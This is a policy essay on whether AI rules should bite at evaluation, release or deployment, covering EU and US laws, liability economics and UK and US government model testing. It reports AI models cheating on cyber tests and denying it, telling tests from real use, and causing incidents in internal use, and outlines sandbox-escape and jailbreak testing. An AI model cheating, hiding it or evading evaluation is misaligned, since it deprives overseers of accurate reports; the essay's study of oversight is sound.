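# Which stage of AI development regulators should target: evaluation, release or deployment

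## The stages of an AI model's life and the powers a government has at each

Governments that want to limit the risks of advanced artificial intelligence have to decide when to step in. A company trains a model, tests it, uses it internally and offers it to outsiders, and other firms then build products on it. Lawmakers can impose duties at any of these stages, and they have chosen different ones. In the European Union, a developer's duties for a general-purpose model begin when it puts the model on the market. California requires developers to publish a report when they first offer a new model to others. Bills in a dozen or so American states would instead regulate the banks, insurers and employers that use AI to make decisions about people.

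Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. American statutes and bills usually identify them by the amount of computation used in training, most often with a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

### Origins of the dispute

Before 2022, most rules that affected AI were written for products or sectors. Medical-device regulators looked at software that reads scans, and bank supervisors looked at the statistical models behind loans. The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, followed the same pattern, and the final law keeps the vocabulary of the law on ordinary goods. Its definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, include "conformity assessment", "CE marking" and "market surveillance authority". Such rules are based on the assumption that a maker knows what its product is for.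 ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022, had no particular purpose, and its popularity surprised EU legislators (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*).

In 2023 attention moved to the developer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee in May that a federal agency should license the most capable models, and in September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included a licensing body. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October, required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government but did not require licences. Britain and the United States also set up public bodies to test models, now called the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). President Trump rescinded the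 order on 20 January 2025. In September 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted the government to have a veto over models.

### From training to use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than a hundred experts, divides the development of a general-purpose system into six steps: data collection, pre-training, post-training, integration into a usable system, deployment and release, and monitoring with updates. Evaluation means testing what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. The report doesn't list it as a separate step because developers alternate between testing and adjusting the model throughout post-training, but it is worth treating separately for legal purposes. The Claude Mythos models, which the American developer Anthropic introduced in 2026, illustrate the sequence.

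Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Only the developer controls the model at this point, and even the developer knows little about its risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that capabilities are hardest to establish during training and may be indeterminate until it ends. Most mistakes are still reversible, since the company can retrain the model or discard it, but nobody can take back a stolen copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

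Evaluation adds knowledge about a model, though the developer usually decides who tests it, for how long and on which version. Before launching Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran internal safety evaluations and had both staff and outsiders attack the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before deployment do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk, and says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A test that wrongly finds a model safe does no harm while the model stays in the laboratory, but it can if the company later acts on the result.

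Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model for real work, often comes before any outsider has access, and outsiders see very little of it. Anthropic put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to work internally on 24 February 2026, after a new 24-hour review of the model's behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after that review, in monitored internal use. Long tasks on networked computers had been hard to test in advance. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic described the final model as "greatly improved". A developer can switch off a model at this stage but cannot necessarily reverse what the model has already done on real systems.

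Release is when a developer first makes a model available to anyone outside the company. *Claude Mythos*, by the blogger thezvi, explains that Anthropic at first kept Mythos Preview from the public because it would have given attackers unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. A successor came out in June in two forms. Anthropic's system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and goes only to a few trusted partners. Both run on the same underlying model, so releasing it meant deciding who would get which version and with what safeguards.

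Whether anyone can undo a release depends on how users get access to the model. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the US government used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from both models soon after their June launch, and Anthropic shut them down for every user worldwide to be sure of complying. Anthropic could do this because customers used the models through its own service. A developer that publishes open weights, meaning parameters anyone can download, cannot shut down the copies people have already downloaded.

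The last group is deployers, organisations that use someone else's model in a product or process. A typical deployer is a company whose customer-service chatbot runs on a rented model. It controls the chatbot's instructions, its data and the decisions that depend on its answers, and it can turn the product off. However, the developer may keep changing the underlying model by fine-tuning it and adding tools. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, tries to cover such changes with the term "substantial modification", defined as a significant change, such as a new feature or the publication of weights, that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary.

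### Six powers

The mildest power a government has is to demand information. California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), makes large developers publish a safety framework, a written policy on which risks they test for and what they will do about them. They must also send summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use to the state, by default every three months. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In September 2026, US senators were considering letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof of reasonable care, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Such powers are limited because a company can only report what it has found out.

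Testing lets officials examine a model themselves. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, asks companies to give agencies 30 days' access to a new model before it goes to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the scheme is voluntary and has gaps if major developers stay out. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would make participation in testing compulsory. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request or face fines of at least $1 million a day.

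Under release approval, or licensing, a developer may not release a model until a public authority permits it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes close to this. It would bar developers from releasing a model unless they take part in the testing programme, but it sets no pass mark, so a developer that took part could release a model that had done badly. The power that Senate negotiators discussed in 2026 would let the government block the release of an unsafe model.

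Once a model is in circulation, a government can still recall it, regulate its use or impose liability for harm. A recall is an order to withdraw or restrict the model. Regulation of use governs what people do with the model rather than the model itself. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from companies using AI in decisions in areas such as banking, insurance, health care and employment. Liability makes someone pay after harm occurs. Under California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, the attorney general could have sought damages if a developer's failure to take reasonable care caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

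The table matches the powers to the stages. Some cells describe possibilities that no legislature has enacted.

| Power | Training | Evaluation | Internal deployment | Release | Use in other firms' products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding information | Safety plan before training starts | Test methods and results | Summaries of risk from internal use | Report published with the model | Incident reports |
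| Testing | Trials of unfinished versions | Government tests of the unreleased model | Tests of the version staff use | Tests of the final version and its safeguards | Tests of the product, repeated after updates |
| Approving | Licence to train | – | Permission for wide internal use | Release approval, or a power to block | Permission for one product, such as a medical device |
| Recalling | – | – | – | Withdrawal of a hosted model; no effect on downloaded weights | Order to disable the product |
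| Regulating use | – | – | Limits on what the developer does with its own model | Conditions on who gets access | Duties on lenders, insurers and employers |
| Imposing liability | Evidence of care or carelessness, once harm occurs | Evidence of what the developer knew | Damages for harm from internal use | Damages from the developer | Damages from the deployer, the developer or both |

Lawmakers have seldom tried to regulate training. SB 1047 was an exception. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, it would have required developers to have a safety protocol before training began and the means to shut a model down. Release attracts more attention because outsiders can see it happen and because the developer ordinarily holds every copy until then.

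### One model, thousands of uses

EU product law relies on the maker of a product, such as a lift, knowing what people will do with it. The AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documents. The Act also defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and fit into many kinds of downstream system. The same model may draft letters for one customer, write software for another and sort job applications for a third. Its developer cannot foresee all of these uses, and an evaluation can test only a small sample of them.

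Deployers know what they use a model for but almost nothing about how it was built. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed. The system card is long but less useful than it looks, because outsiders cannot reproduce several of its strongest benchmark results, as Simula found. Fuller disclosure might not be enough either. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a tendency to deceive, for instance, would get into a model during training, where users have little ability to detect it. Users could be among those harmed if a model defrauded or blackmailed them.

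They also worry that rules on how AI is used could be burdensome. They think HB 1709 defined a "decision" so broadly that an employer who used a language model to help draft a job description might have owed the state an impact assessment. Better drafting could fix that, but it would not give the employer information about how the model was built.

### Model, use and company

The stage a law targets determines when its duties must be met. Lawmakers decide separately who or what the law covers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan distinguish between rules that target models, uses and companies.

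SB 1047 targeted models based on the compute used to train them. OpenAI's o1-mini exposed the weakness of that measure, because it was a small model that almost certainly fell below the bill's compute threshold but outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. HB 1709 targeted uses of AI, regardless of the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour targeting companies, partly because companies change more slowly than models do. As an example, they suggest that a law could cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

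These targets are different from stages, although rules on models often apply at release and rules on uses often apply at deployment. A single statute can mix targets and stages. SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It adds heavier duties for those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, and some of these duties fall due at release. Each of these conditions is a trigger, an event or property that makes a legal duty apply. The U.S. House of Representatives bill relies more on size, with a top tier for developers that, over 36 months, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. New York's amended law excludes companies that only use, host or build on other people's models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier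 AI Developers* (2026).

### What the laws call each stage

The EU AI Act's central term is "placing on the market", which means the first time anyone makes a system or model available on the Union market in the course of business, whether for money or free. Duties on general-purpose models apply from that moment, and the Act's *Recital 97* deals separately with models a developer keeps to itself. Another term, "putting into service", covers a system's first use by a deployer or by its own provider, and does not apply to models.

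American bills tend to use "deploy", but they define it differently. Under California's SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same wording. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition covers any access outside the developer's custody, including open-source release, and has no exception for evaluators. A bill before the Rhode Island Legislature defines deploying as using a high-risk system in making a consequential decision, such as whether to grant a loan. A bank that screens borrowers with a rented model therefore deploys AI under Rhode Island's definition but not California's, while Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 was a deployment only under California's.

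The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026, would put the development of frontier models under federal rules and leave deployment largely to the states (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, American Action Forum doubts that this boundary will hold, because models keep changing after release through fine-tuning, updates and integration.

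In the following chapters, "release" means the developer first giving outsiders access to a model, whatever a statute calls it. California's "deploy" and the EU's "placing on the market" both roughly correspond to release. "Deployment" means running a model for real tasks, whoever runs it and whether or not the public has access to it.

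## The costs of acting before harm and after it

Safety standards, compulsory tests and licences take effect before any harm occurs, while lawsuits, fines and recalls usually come afterwards. Economists call the first approach ex ante and the second ex post. Testing delays useful products and blocks some safe ones. Waiting lets some harm happen, and whoever caused it may be unable to pay for the damage.

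### When safety rules work better than liability

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argued that four conditions determine when a government should set safety rules and when it should make people pay for the harm they cause.

The choice between regulating before harm and imposing liability after it depends partly on who knows more about the risk. If a company understands its own activity better than officials do, liability has the advantage. A company that expects to pay for accidents will look for the cheapest ways to prevent them, while officials writing a rule would have to guess what those are.

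Another consideration is whether the company can pay for the harm it causes. A firm with $1 billion in assets can lose no more in a $100 billion accident than in a $1 billion one, so the threat of damages gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger accident. Safety rules don't have this weakness, since the firm has to comply before anything goes wrong.

The company may also escape a lawsuit altogether because victims don't know who harmed them or can't prove it. The more often this happens, the weaker the deterrent. But liability is usually cheaper to administer than inspection, because courts deal only with harm that has occurred, while an inspector has to check safe firms as well as dangerous ones.

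Shavell concluded that liability is appropriate for the accidents that lead to ordinary lawsuits, and that serious hazards to health and the environment need direct regulation. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), shows why governments generally do best to use both. Rules are imprecise because officials lack information, and liability is weaker when those who cause harm might escape suit or go bankrupt, so each tool makes up for some of the other's failures.

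Developers of frontier AI know far more about their models than any agency does, which favours liability, but they could not pay for a catastrophe, which weakens the case for it. A law professor's proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make all frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible company could afford, modelled on the guaranty funds that American states run for failed insurers. This would give each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety, though the industry's combined assets are limited too. Insurers might also supervise developers to reduce claims, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that they could do so only for harms that the law makes developers pay for.

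Liability also affects how much developers know about risks. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence suits as the main form of AI liability but argues that they discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society relies on developers to discover them. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers are investigating properly.

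Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, reach a similar result mathematically. In their model, a firm divides its resources between developing a product and looking for harm, and the regulator can act only once the product is on the market. If the regulator would allow a product whose harm is unknown, a firm that finds and reveals harm gains nothing and pays a fine. If the regulator would ban such a product, revealing the harm could prevent the ban, but the fines that make the regulator behave efficiently are so high that the firm would earn no profit anyway. The firm therefore does not look for harm in either case. Their analysis mainly concerns products that makers cannot easily modify, so it probably applies less well to a hosted AI model than to a product like asbestos. Still, it weakens the argument for leaving safety to the party that knows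 most, because that party may choose not to look for harm.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that people can control a technology in its early stages but do not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then, customers and suppliers depend on the technology and resist changes to it.

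*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) applies the first half of this argument to AI. It argues that governments should focus more on what happens after harm, because even sophisticated risk assessments cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only when people use a system in the real world. This is a good reason not to rely on advance rules alone, but it is less persuasive for a harm so large that nobody could compensate the victims.

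Collingridge wanted societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. His term "control cost" means the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out to be wrong. Low fixed investment, small steps and a range of alternatives keep it down. An AI developer can lower the control cost by hosting the model itself, starting with a small group of users and keeping the previous version available. Releasing a model's weights openly is irreversible. Genus and Stirling think Collingridge said much less about politics. In their view, he wanted the people whom a technology affects to take part in decisions, but did not explain how to identify them or give them real influence.

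The dilemma is real but has often proved manageable. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, examines several decades of experience with environmental and safety risks. It counts nuclear power among the successes, with reservations about waste and weapons, even though Collingridge thought that technology showed his dilemma most strongly. Nobody could reliably calculate the chance of an accident, but strong control made up for this because the risk came from a small number of plants with technically competent operators, and engineers could build in several layers of protection.

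The article finds that governments have struggled more with newly discovered causes of harm, with risks that depend on how people behave, and with technologies too diffuse to define. It puts AI in the last group, which seems right for AI's many uses but less so for its development. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so training and release look more like nuclear power. Officials can therefore control AI most easily before release, although that is when they know least about the harm it might cause.

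### How much it costs to undo a decision

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, turn this trade-off into a calculation. A regulator has to allow or block an activity without knowing its effect on social welfare, which they call θ. If the activity goes ahead, everyone learns θ after one period. The regulator can then let it continue, in which case the later effects are worth n times θ, or order the firm to undo it at a cost of k. Undoing makes sense only if the future harm exceeds k. The value of allowing the activity at the start is therefore

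W = E[θ] + n × P(continue) × E[θ | continue] − k × P(undo)

where E means an average and P a probability. The regulator gets the average effect in the first period, plus the later effects in the cases that turn out well enough to continue, minus the cost of undoing the rest.

In this model, the regulator should block an activity in advance only if its expected effect is negative and k, the difficulty of reversing the decision, is above a certain threshold. When the decision is easy to reverse, it can make sense to allow an activity that will probably do harm, because a short trial shows whether it is beneficial after all. Greater uncertainty strengthens the argument for a trial if the average effect stays the same, because the regulator can keep the very good outcomes and stop the very bad ones. Whether uncertainty is a reason to block a technology, as people who favour caution often argue,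 therefore depends on how hard the decision is to reverse.

The possibility of a later reversal may deter firms from projects that would have benefited society, and a regulator can sometimes do better by promising not to reopen its decision. Firms may also make reversal expensive on purpose. American and European authorities approved Facebook's $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, and Ottaviani and Wickelgren note that Facebook later began integrating the two platforms, which would make a break-up costlier. An AI developer has a similar incentive to get its model into customers' systems quickly.

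### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, the regulator learns nothing unless the activity goes ahead. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) adds a period of testing before launch. Evidence arrives gradually both before and after launch, and everyone updates their estimate of the probability that the product is good. Testing costs money. Evidence from the market is free, but a bad product does harm in the meantime.

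The best policy sets three thresholds for the probability that a product is good. Before launch, the developer should abandon the product if the probability falls to a low threshold, s, and launch it if the probability rises to a high one, S. After launch, the developer should withdraw the product if the probability falls to z, which lies between s and S. In an invented example, s might be 20%, z 50% and S 90%. A product with a 40% chance of being good would then be too doubtful to keep selling but still worth testing.

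A firm without regulation would do none of this. It earns the same from good and bad products in the model, so it launches at once and never withdraws. Henry and colleagues compare three ways of changing its behaviour:

- Under liability, the firm pays for as long as a bad product stays on the market. If the firm also captures the whole benefit of a good product, making it pay for all the harm produces the ideal result without a regulator. A vaccine maker captures only part of the benefit, because vaccination also protects other people. Full liability would then make it abandon tests too early, launch too late and withdraw too soon.
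- Under withdrawal regulation, an agency orders the product off the market at a set threshold. The firm keeps what it has earned until then, so it has more reason to continue testing than under liability that leads to withdrawal at the same point.
- Under authorisation, the agency controls both launch and withdrawal. The firm still decides when to give up on testing, and it may give up too early or too late.

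The best combination of launch and withdrawal thresholds and liability depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. When that share is small, the agency should set both thresholds at their ideal levels and use liability to stop firms from spending too long on doubtful products. When it is large, the government should drop liability and make both thresholds more lenient, or firms will develop too few useful products.

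Henry and colleagues think this roughly matches practice. Lawsuits are the main check on ordinary consumer goods. Drugs go through long clinical trials, and liability is rare. Aircraft are in between, since liability is important and certification is fairly lenient. Boeing's 737 MAX took 394 days from first flight to certification, while drugs average twelve years from pre-clinical testing to approval. But two of those aircraft crashed, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, so the comparison is better evidence of what regulators do than of whether they are right.

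Frontier AI may well have large spillovers, which would put it nearer to drugs, but several of the model's assumptions fit it badly. Test results are public in the model, whereas AI developers decide most of what outsiders see. Withdrawing a product in the model is also free and complete. In the main version, harm builds up over time, which gives the regulator a chance to react, and the firm can always pay for it. A sudden catastrophe would violate both of these last two assumptions.

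### Rules between training and deployment

Officials can also examine an algorithm after training but before anyone relies on it, which they can seldom do with human judgement. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) call this the ex-interim stage in *Regulating Algorithms*. They distinguish the stage a rule covers from the time when officials check compliance. For example, a rule might cover how a company trains a model, but officials might check compliance only after something has gone wrong. American discrimination law already works somewhat like this. If an employer's screening tool selects more men than women, the difference can trigger an inquiry into whether the employer had a business reason for choosing the tool.

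The paper's main example is a lender choosing between a risky and a conservative algorithm. Good and bad economic times are equally likely. The training data look encouraging with probability 3/4, in which case good times follow with probability 2/3. When the data don't look encouraging, bad times are certain. The regulator wants the risky algorithm when the data look encouraging and the conservative one when they don't, but the lender always prefers the risky one. Auditing the lender's choice costs c.

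| Policy | Value to the regulator | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 2 | 4 |
| Ban on the risky algorithm before training | 2 | 2.5 |
| Heavy penalty for any bad outcome | 2 | 2.5 |
| Audit before deployment | 2.75 − c | 3.75 |
| Audit only after a bad outcome | 2.75 − c/4 | 3.75 |

A ban applies regardless of what the training data show. A penalty for bad outcomes punishes bad luck, so the lender is cautious even when the data are encouraging. In an audit, the regulator checks whether the lender's choice was reasonable given what it knew. Auditing only after a bad outcome is cheaper because a lender that follows the rule has a bad outcome in only a quarter of cases. If each audit costs c, auditing before deployment is better than having no rules when c is below 0.75, while auditing after a bad outcome is better for any c up to 3.

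Bad outcomes are equally common under the two kinds of audit, because the threat of a penalty leads the lender to make a good choice in advance. The later audit therefore saves money without causing more harm. This no longer holds if the penalty is too small to matter or the lender is too poor to pay it. Gillis and colleagues say that officials should enforce the rule before deployment in those cases. An audit after a catastrophe would cost less by their measure but would be of little use.

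Earlier checks also have practical limits. A regulator may not understand a complicated algorithm and may have to rely on a simplified description, which helps only if it keeps the features that the regulator and the company disagree about. The stages are also harder to tell apart when a developer tries out a system on a small scale inside the company.

### A worked example

An example with invented figures illustrates the main trade-off. A new AI model will be useful for 12 months and has a 5% chance of being dangerous. A safe model produces 10 units of benefit a month. A dangerous one causes a loss of 100 units a month for two months, until its developer withdraws it.

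Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. A safe model produces 10 units of benefit a month for 12 months, and a dangerous one causes 200 units of harm. Releasing the model immediately yields 0.95 × 120 − 0.05 × 200 = 104 units on average. Now suppose a one-month test catches 70% of dangerous models but wrongly stops 10% of safe ones. A safe model that passes has 11 useful months left, so the expected benefit is 0.95 × 0.9 × 110 = 94.05 units. The test misses 30% of dangerous models, so the expected harm is 0.05 × 0.3 × 200 = 3 units. Testing first therefore yields 91.05 units on average, which is worse than releasing immediately.

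The answer changes if nobody can limit the harm:

| If the model is dangerous | Release immediately | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| The developer withdraws it after two months | 104 | 91.05 |
| Nobody can withdraw it, and it loses 100 every month | 54 | 77.55 |
| It causes a single loss of 1,000 before anyone can react | 64 | 79.05 |

The test is equally accurate in every row. The difference comes from how much damage a dangerous model does once it is out.

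To find the break-even point, start with what the test costs. A month's delay loses 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 units, and wrongly stopping safe models loses another 0.95 × 0.1 × 110 = 10.45, which makes 19.95 in total. The test prevents a loss, L, whenever the model is dangerous and the test catches it. Testing first is therefore better when

probability of danger × detection rate × L > cost of delay and false stops

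or 0.05 × 0.7 × L > 19.95, which means a loss above 570. At 100 a month, a dangerous model would have to stay in use for almost six months before the test paid for itself. Fast withdrawal can thus replace a test when harm accumulates slowly, but it does nothing about a loss that comes all at once.

The break-even loss depends heavily on how good the test is. If models can distinguish a test from real use and the detection rate falls to 35%, the break-even loss is 1,140. If the test never stopped a safe model, it would be 271. A pass only lowers the chance of danger from 5% to about 1.7%, so if a single loss would exceed 6,270, even a model that had passed would not be worth releasing.

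Shavell's conditions explain why a developer might skip a test that society needs. Assume the developer receives all the benefits and courts make it pay for harm. If it has assets of 400 units, it can lose at most 400, which is below the break-even point of 570, so it would release the model untested even if the public stood to lose 1,000. A richer developer with a 50% chance of escaping a lawsuit would do the same, since it would expect to pay only 500.

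### What the example leaves out

In a competitive market, a developer that delays release by a month might lose its place, while customers lose little because they can use a rival's model. Figueroa and colleagues find that when firms compete for the whole market, each spends less on looking for harm than a monopolist would. Their combined spending can still be higher because more firms are looking, especially if luck largely decides who wins. Requiring every competitor to test would reduce the disadvantage of testing, but not against developers outside the law's reach.

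The example also ignores what is learned from use. Real customers reveal faults and benefits that a test misses, so delay is worse than the example implies. Ottaviani and Wickelgren's result suggests that this omission matters most when withdrawal is easy. Giving a few users early access might provide much of the information at lower risk, but the example considers only immediate release and a month's test.

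Finally, the example counts no harm from a model before its release, and the incidents during Anthropic's internal use of Claude Mythos Preview are a reason to doubt that. If a dangerous model caused 100 units of damage during its month of testing, the value of testing first would fall by 5 units. A longer test would add to that damage unless the developer restricted what the model could do during it.

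## Government testing before release

The worked example in the last chapter took a test's accuracy as given. Whether real tests are accurate enough to justify delaying a model depends on who runs them, what the developer hands over and how much time the testers have. The two public bodies that test frontier models before release, AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States, both rely on developers to cooperate. In June 2026 President Trump added a scheme to give security agencies early access to the most capable models. The scheme is formally voluntary, though critics think it works as a licence.

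### How a test runs

Neither body can demand a model, so a test starts with an agreement. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. They allow evaluation before a model's public release, further assessment afterwards and joint research, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They also allow tests in classified settings, which is useful when the testers' questions would reveal information about weapons.

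The developer then supplies a version of the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can tell whether the model is unable to plan a cyberattack or only refuses to. The difference matters because a user may later find a way around the refusal, or a thief may steal the weights and remove the safeguards.

To assess cyber risks, testers give the model exercises such as finding a flaw in a program. They also run harder trials on a cyber range, a simulated computer network. The model works as an agent, running commands and using tools by itself over many steps. It starts with limited access and must reach a goal, such as control of the whole network. Testers record how often it succeeds and what each attempt costs.

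Biological and chemical risks are harder to measure because testers cannot let a model help make a real weapon. Instead, they can ask the model expert-level questions or see whether it helps people with harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. It is uncertain how well these tests predict a real attack, since an attacker would also need materials, equipment and practice.

To test for loss of control, testers give a model a chance to act against its operators' wishes. They might set it a task that it can finish only by breaking a rule, or see whether it can get out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. They study its actions and, if the developer lets them, the reasoning text it writes as it works. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) also lists safeguards and influence on people among the subjects AISI covers. To test safeguards, red-teamers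 (people whose job is to attack a system) look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, and record how long the search takes.

Afterwards the testers tell the developer what they found. Experts from other US agencies can join CAISI's evaluations and send feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. The public may hear nothing about the tests; the Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about them. The developer then decides what to do. NIST writes of "voluntary product improvements", and neither CAISI nor AISI can make a company fix a fault or postpone a launch.

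### AISI and CAISI

The AI Security Institute is, by its own description, a directorate of Britain's science ministry and not an independent regulator with its own powers. It grew out of a taskforce that the government launched in 2023 with an initial £100 million. Early on, it had recruited over 30 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also advertises "priority access to top models". By December 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

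CAISI has narrower ambitions and, judging by public figures, less money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in 2024. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models not yet released. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

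That renegotiation shows how much CAISI's work depends on whoever runs the Commerce Department. A bill from Senator Todd Young, co-sponsored by Senator Maria Cantwell, would write the centre into law and require it to develop voluntary testing standards. This would make CAISI harder to abolish or redirect, but developers could still decline testing.

Relying on goodwill might also make testers reluctant to embarrass the companies that supply the models, though there is some evidence against this in Britain. In July 2026, AISI published its finding that all five frontier models it had checked for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

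### Executive Order 14409

The American scheme followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had unusual hacking abilities. In May, Trump called off signing a draft order that would have let companies give the government access to their models up to 90 days before wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The version he signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* cites press reports that the shorter period was critical to winning over a sceptical industry.

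Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the testing scheme. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. NIST has only a consulting role, and the order never mentions CAISI.

Clause 3(a) directs these agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the designation after consulting other officials. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Because the designation depends only on hacking ability, a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would not qualify, even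 though AISI would test for that ability.

Clause 3(b) describes a voluntary framework with three parts. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered, which may be the only way to find out because the threshold is secret. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Finally, they can work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

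The government's 30-day period comes before a developer releases a model to "trusted partners". Just Security points out that press reports often wrongly describe it as 30 days before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to selected companies on 1 March and to everyone on 1 April, the period would begin around 30 January, two months before the public launch. The order doesn't define "trusted partner" or limit how long partners may have a model to themselves. In Just Security's reading, a developer and the government could restrict a model to those partners indefinitely.

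Besides testing, the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. If a new model can find thousands of flaws, the people who maintain the software need it before attackers get it. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations, and that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

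Under clause 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Section 5, which is less well known, also bears on the argument about licensing. It preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws and gives nobody a right they could enforce against the government in court, so a developer could not sue under the order if officials kept a model for 40 days.

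### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and went over it with companies at the White House on 4 August. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among those present. The companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not establish, including which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

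Most of what is known about the framework comes from people who were briefed on it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. It leaves out open models, which a later chapter discusses. If that account is right, the definition could extend beyond the cyber capabilities in clause 3(a), though the NSA's classified threshold may narrow it.

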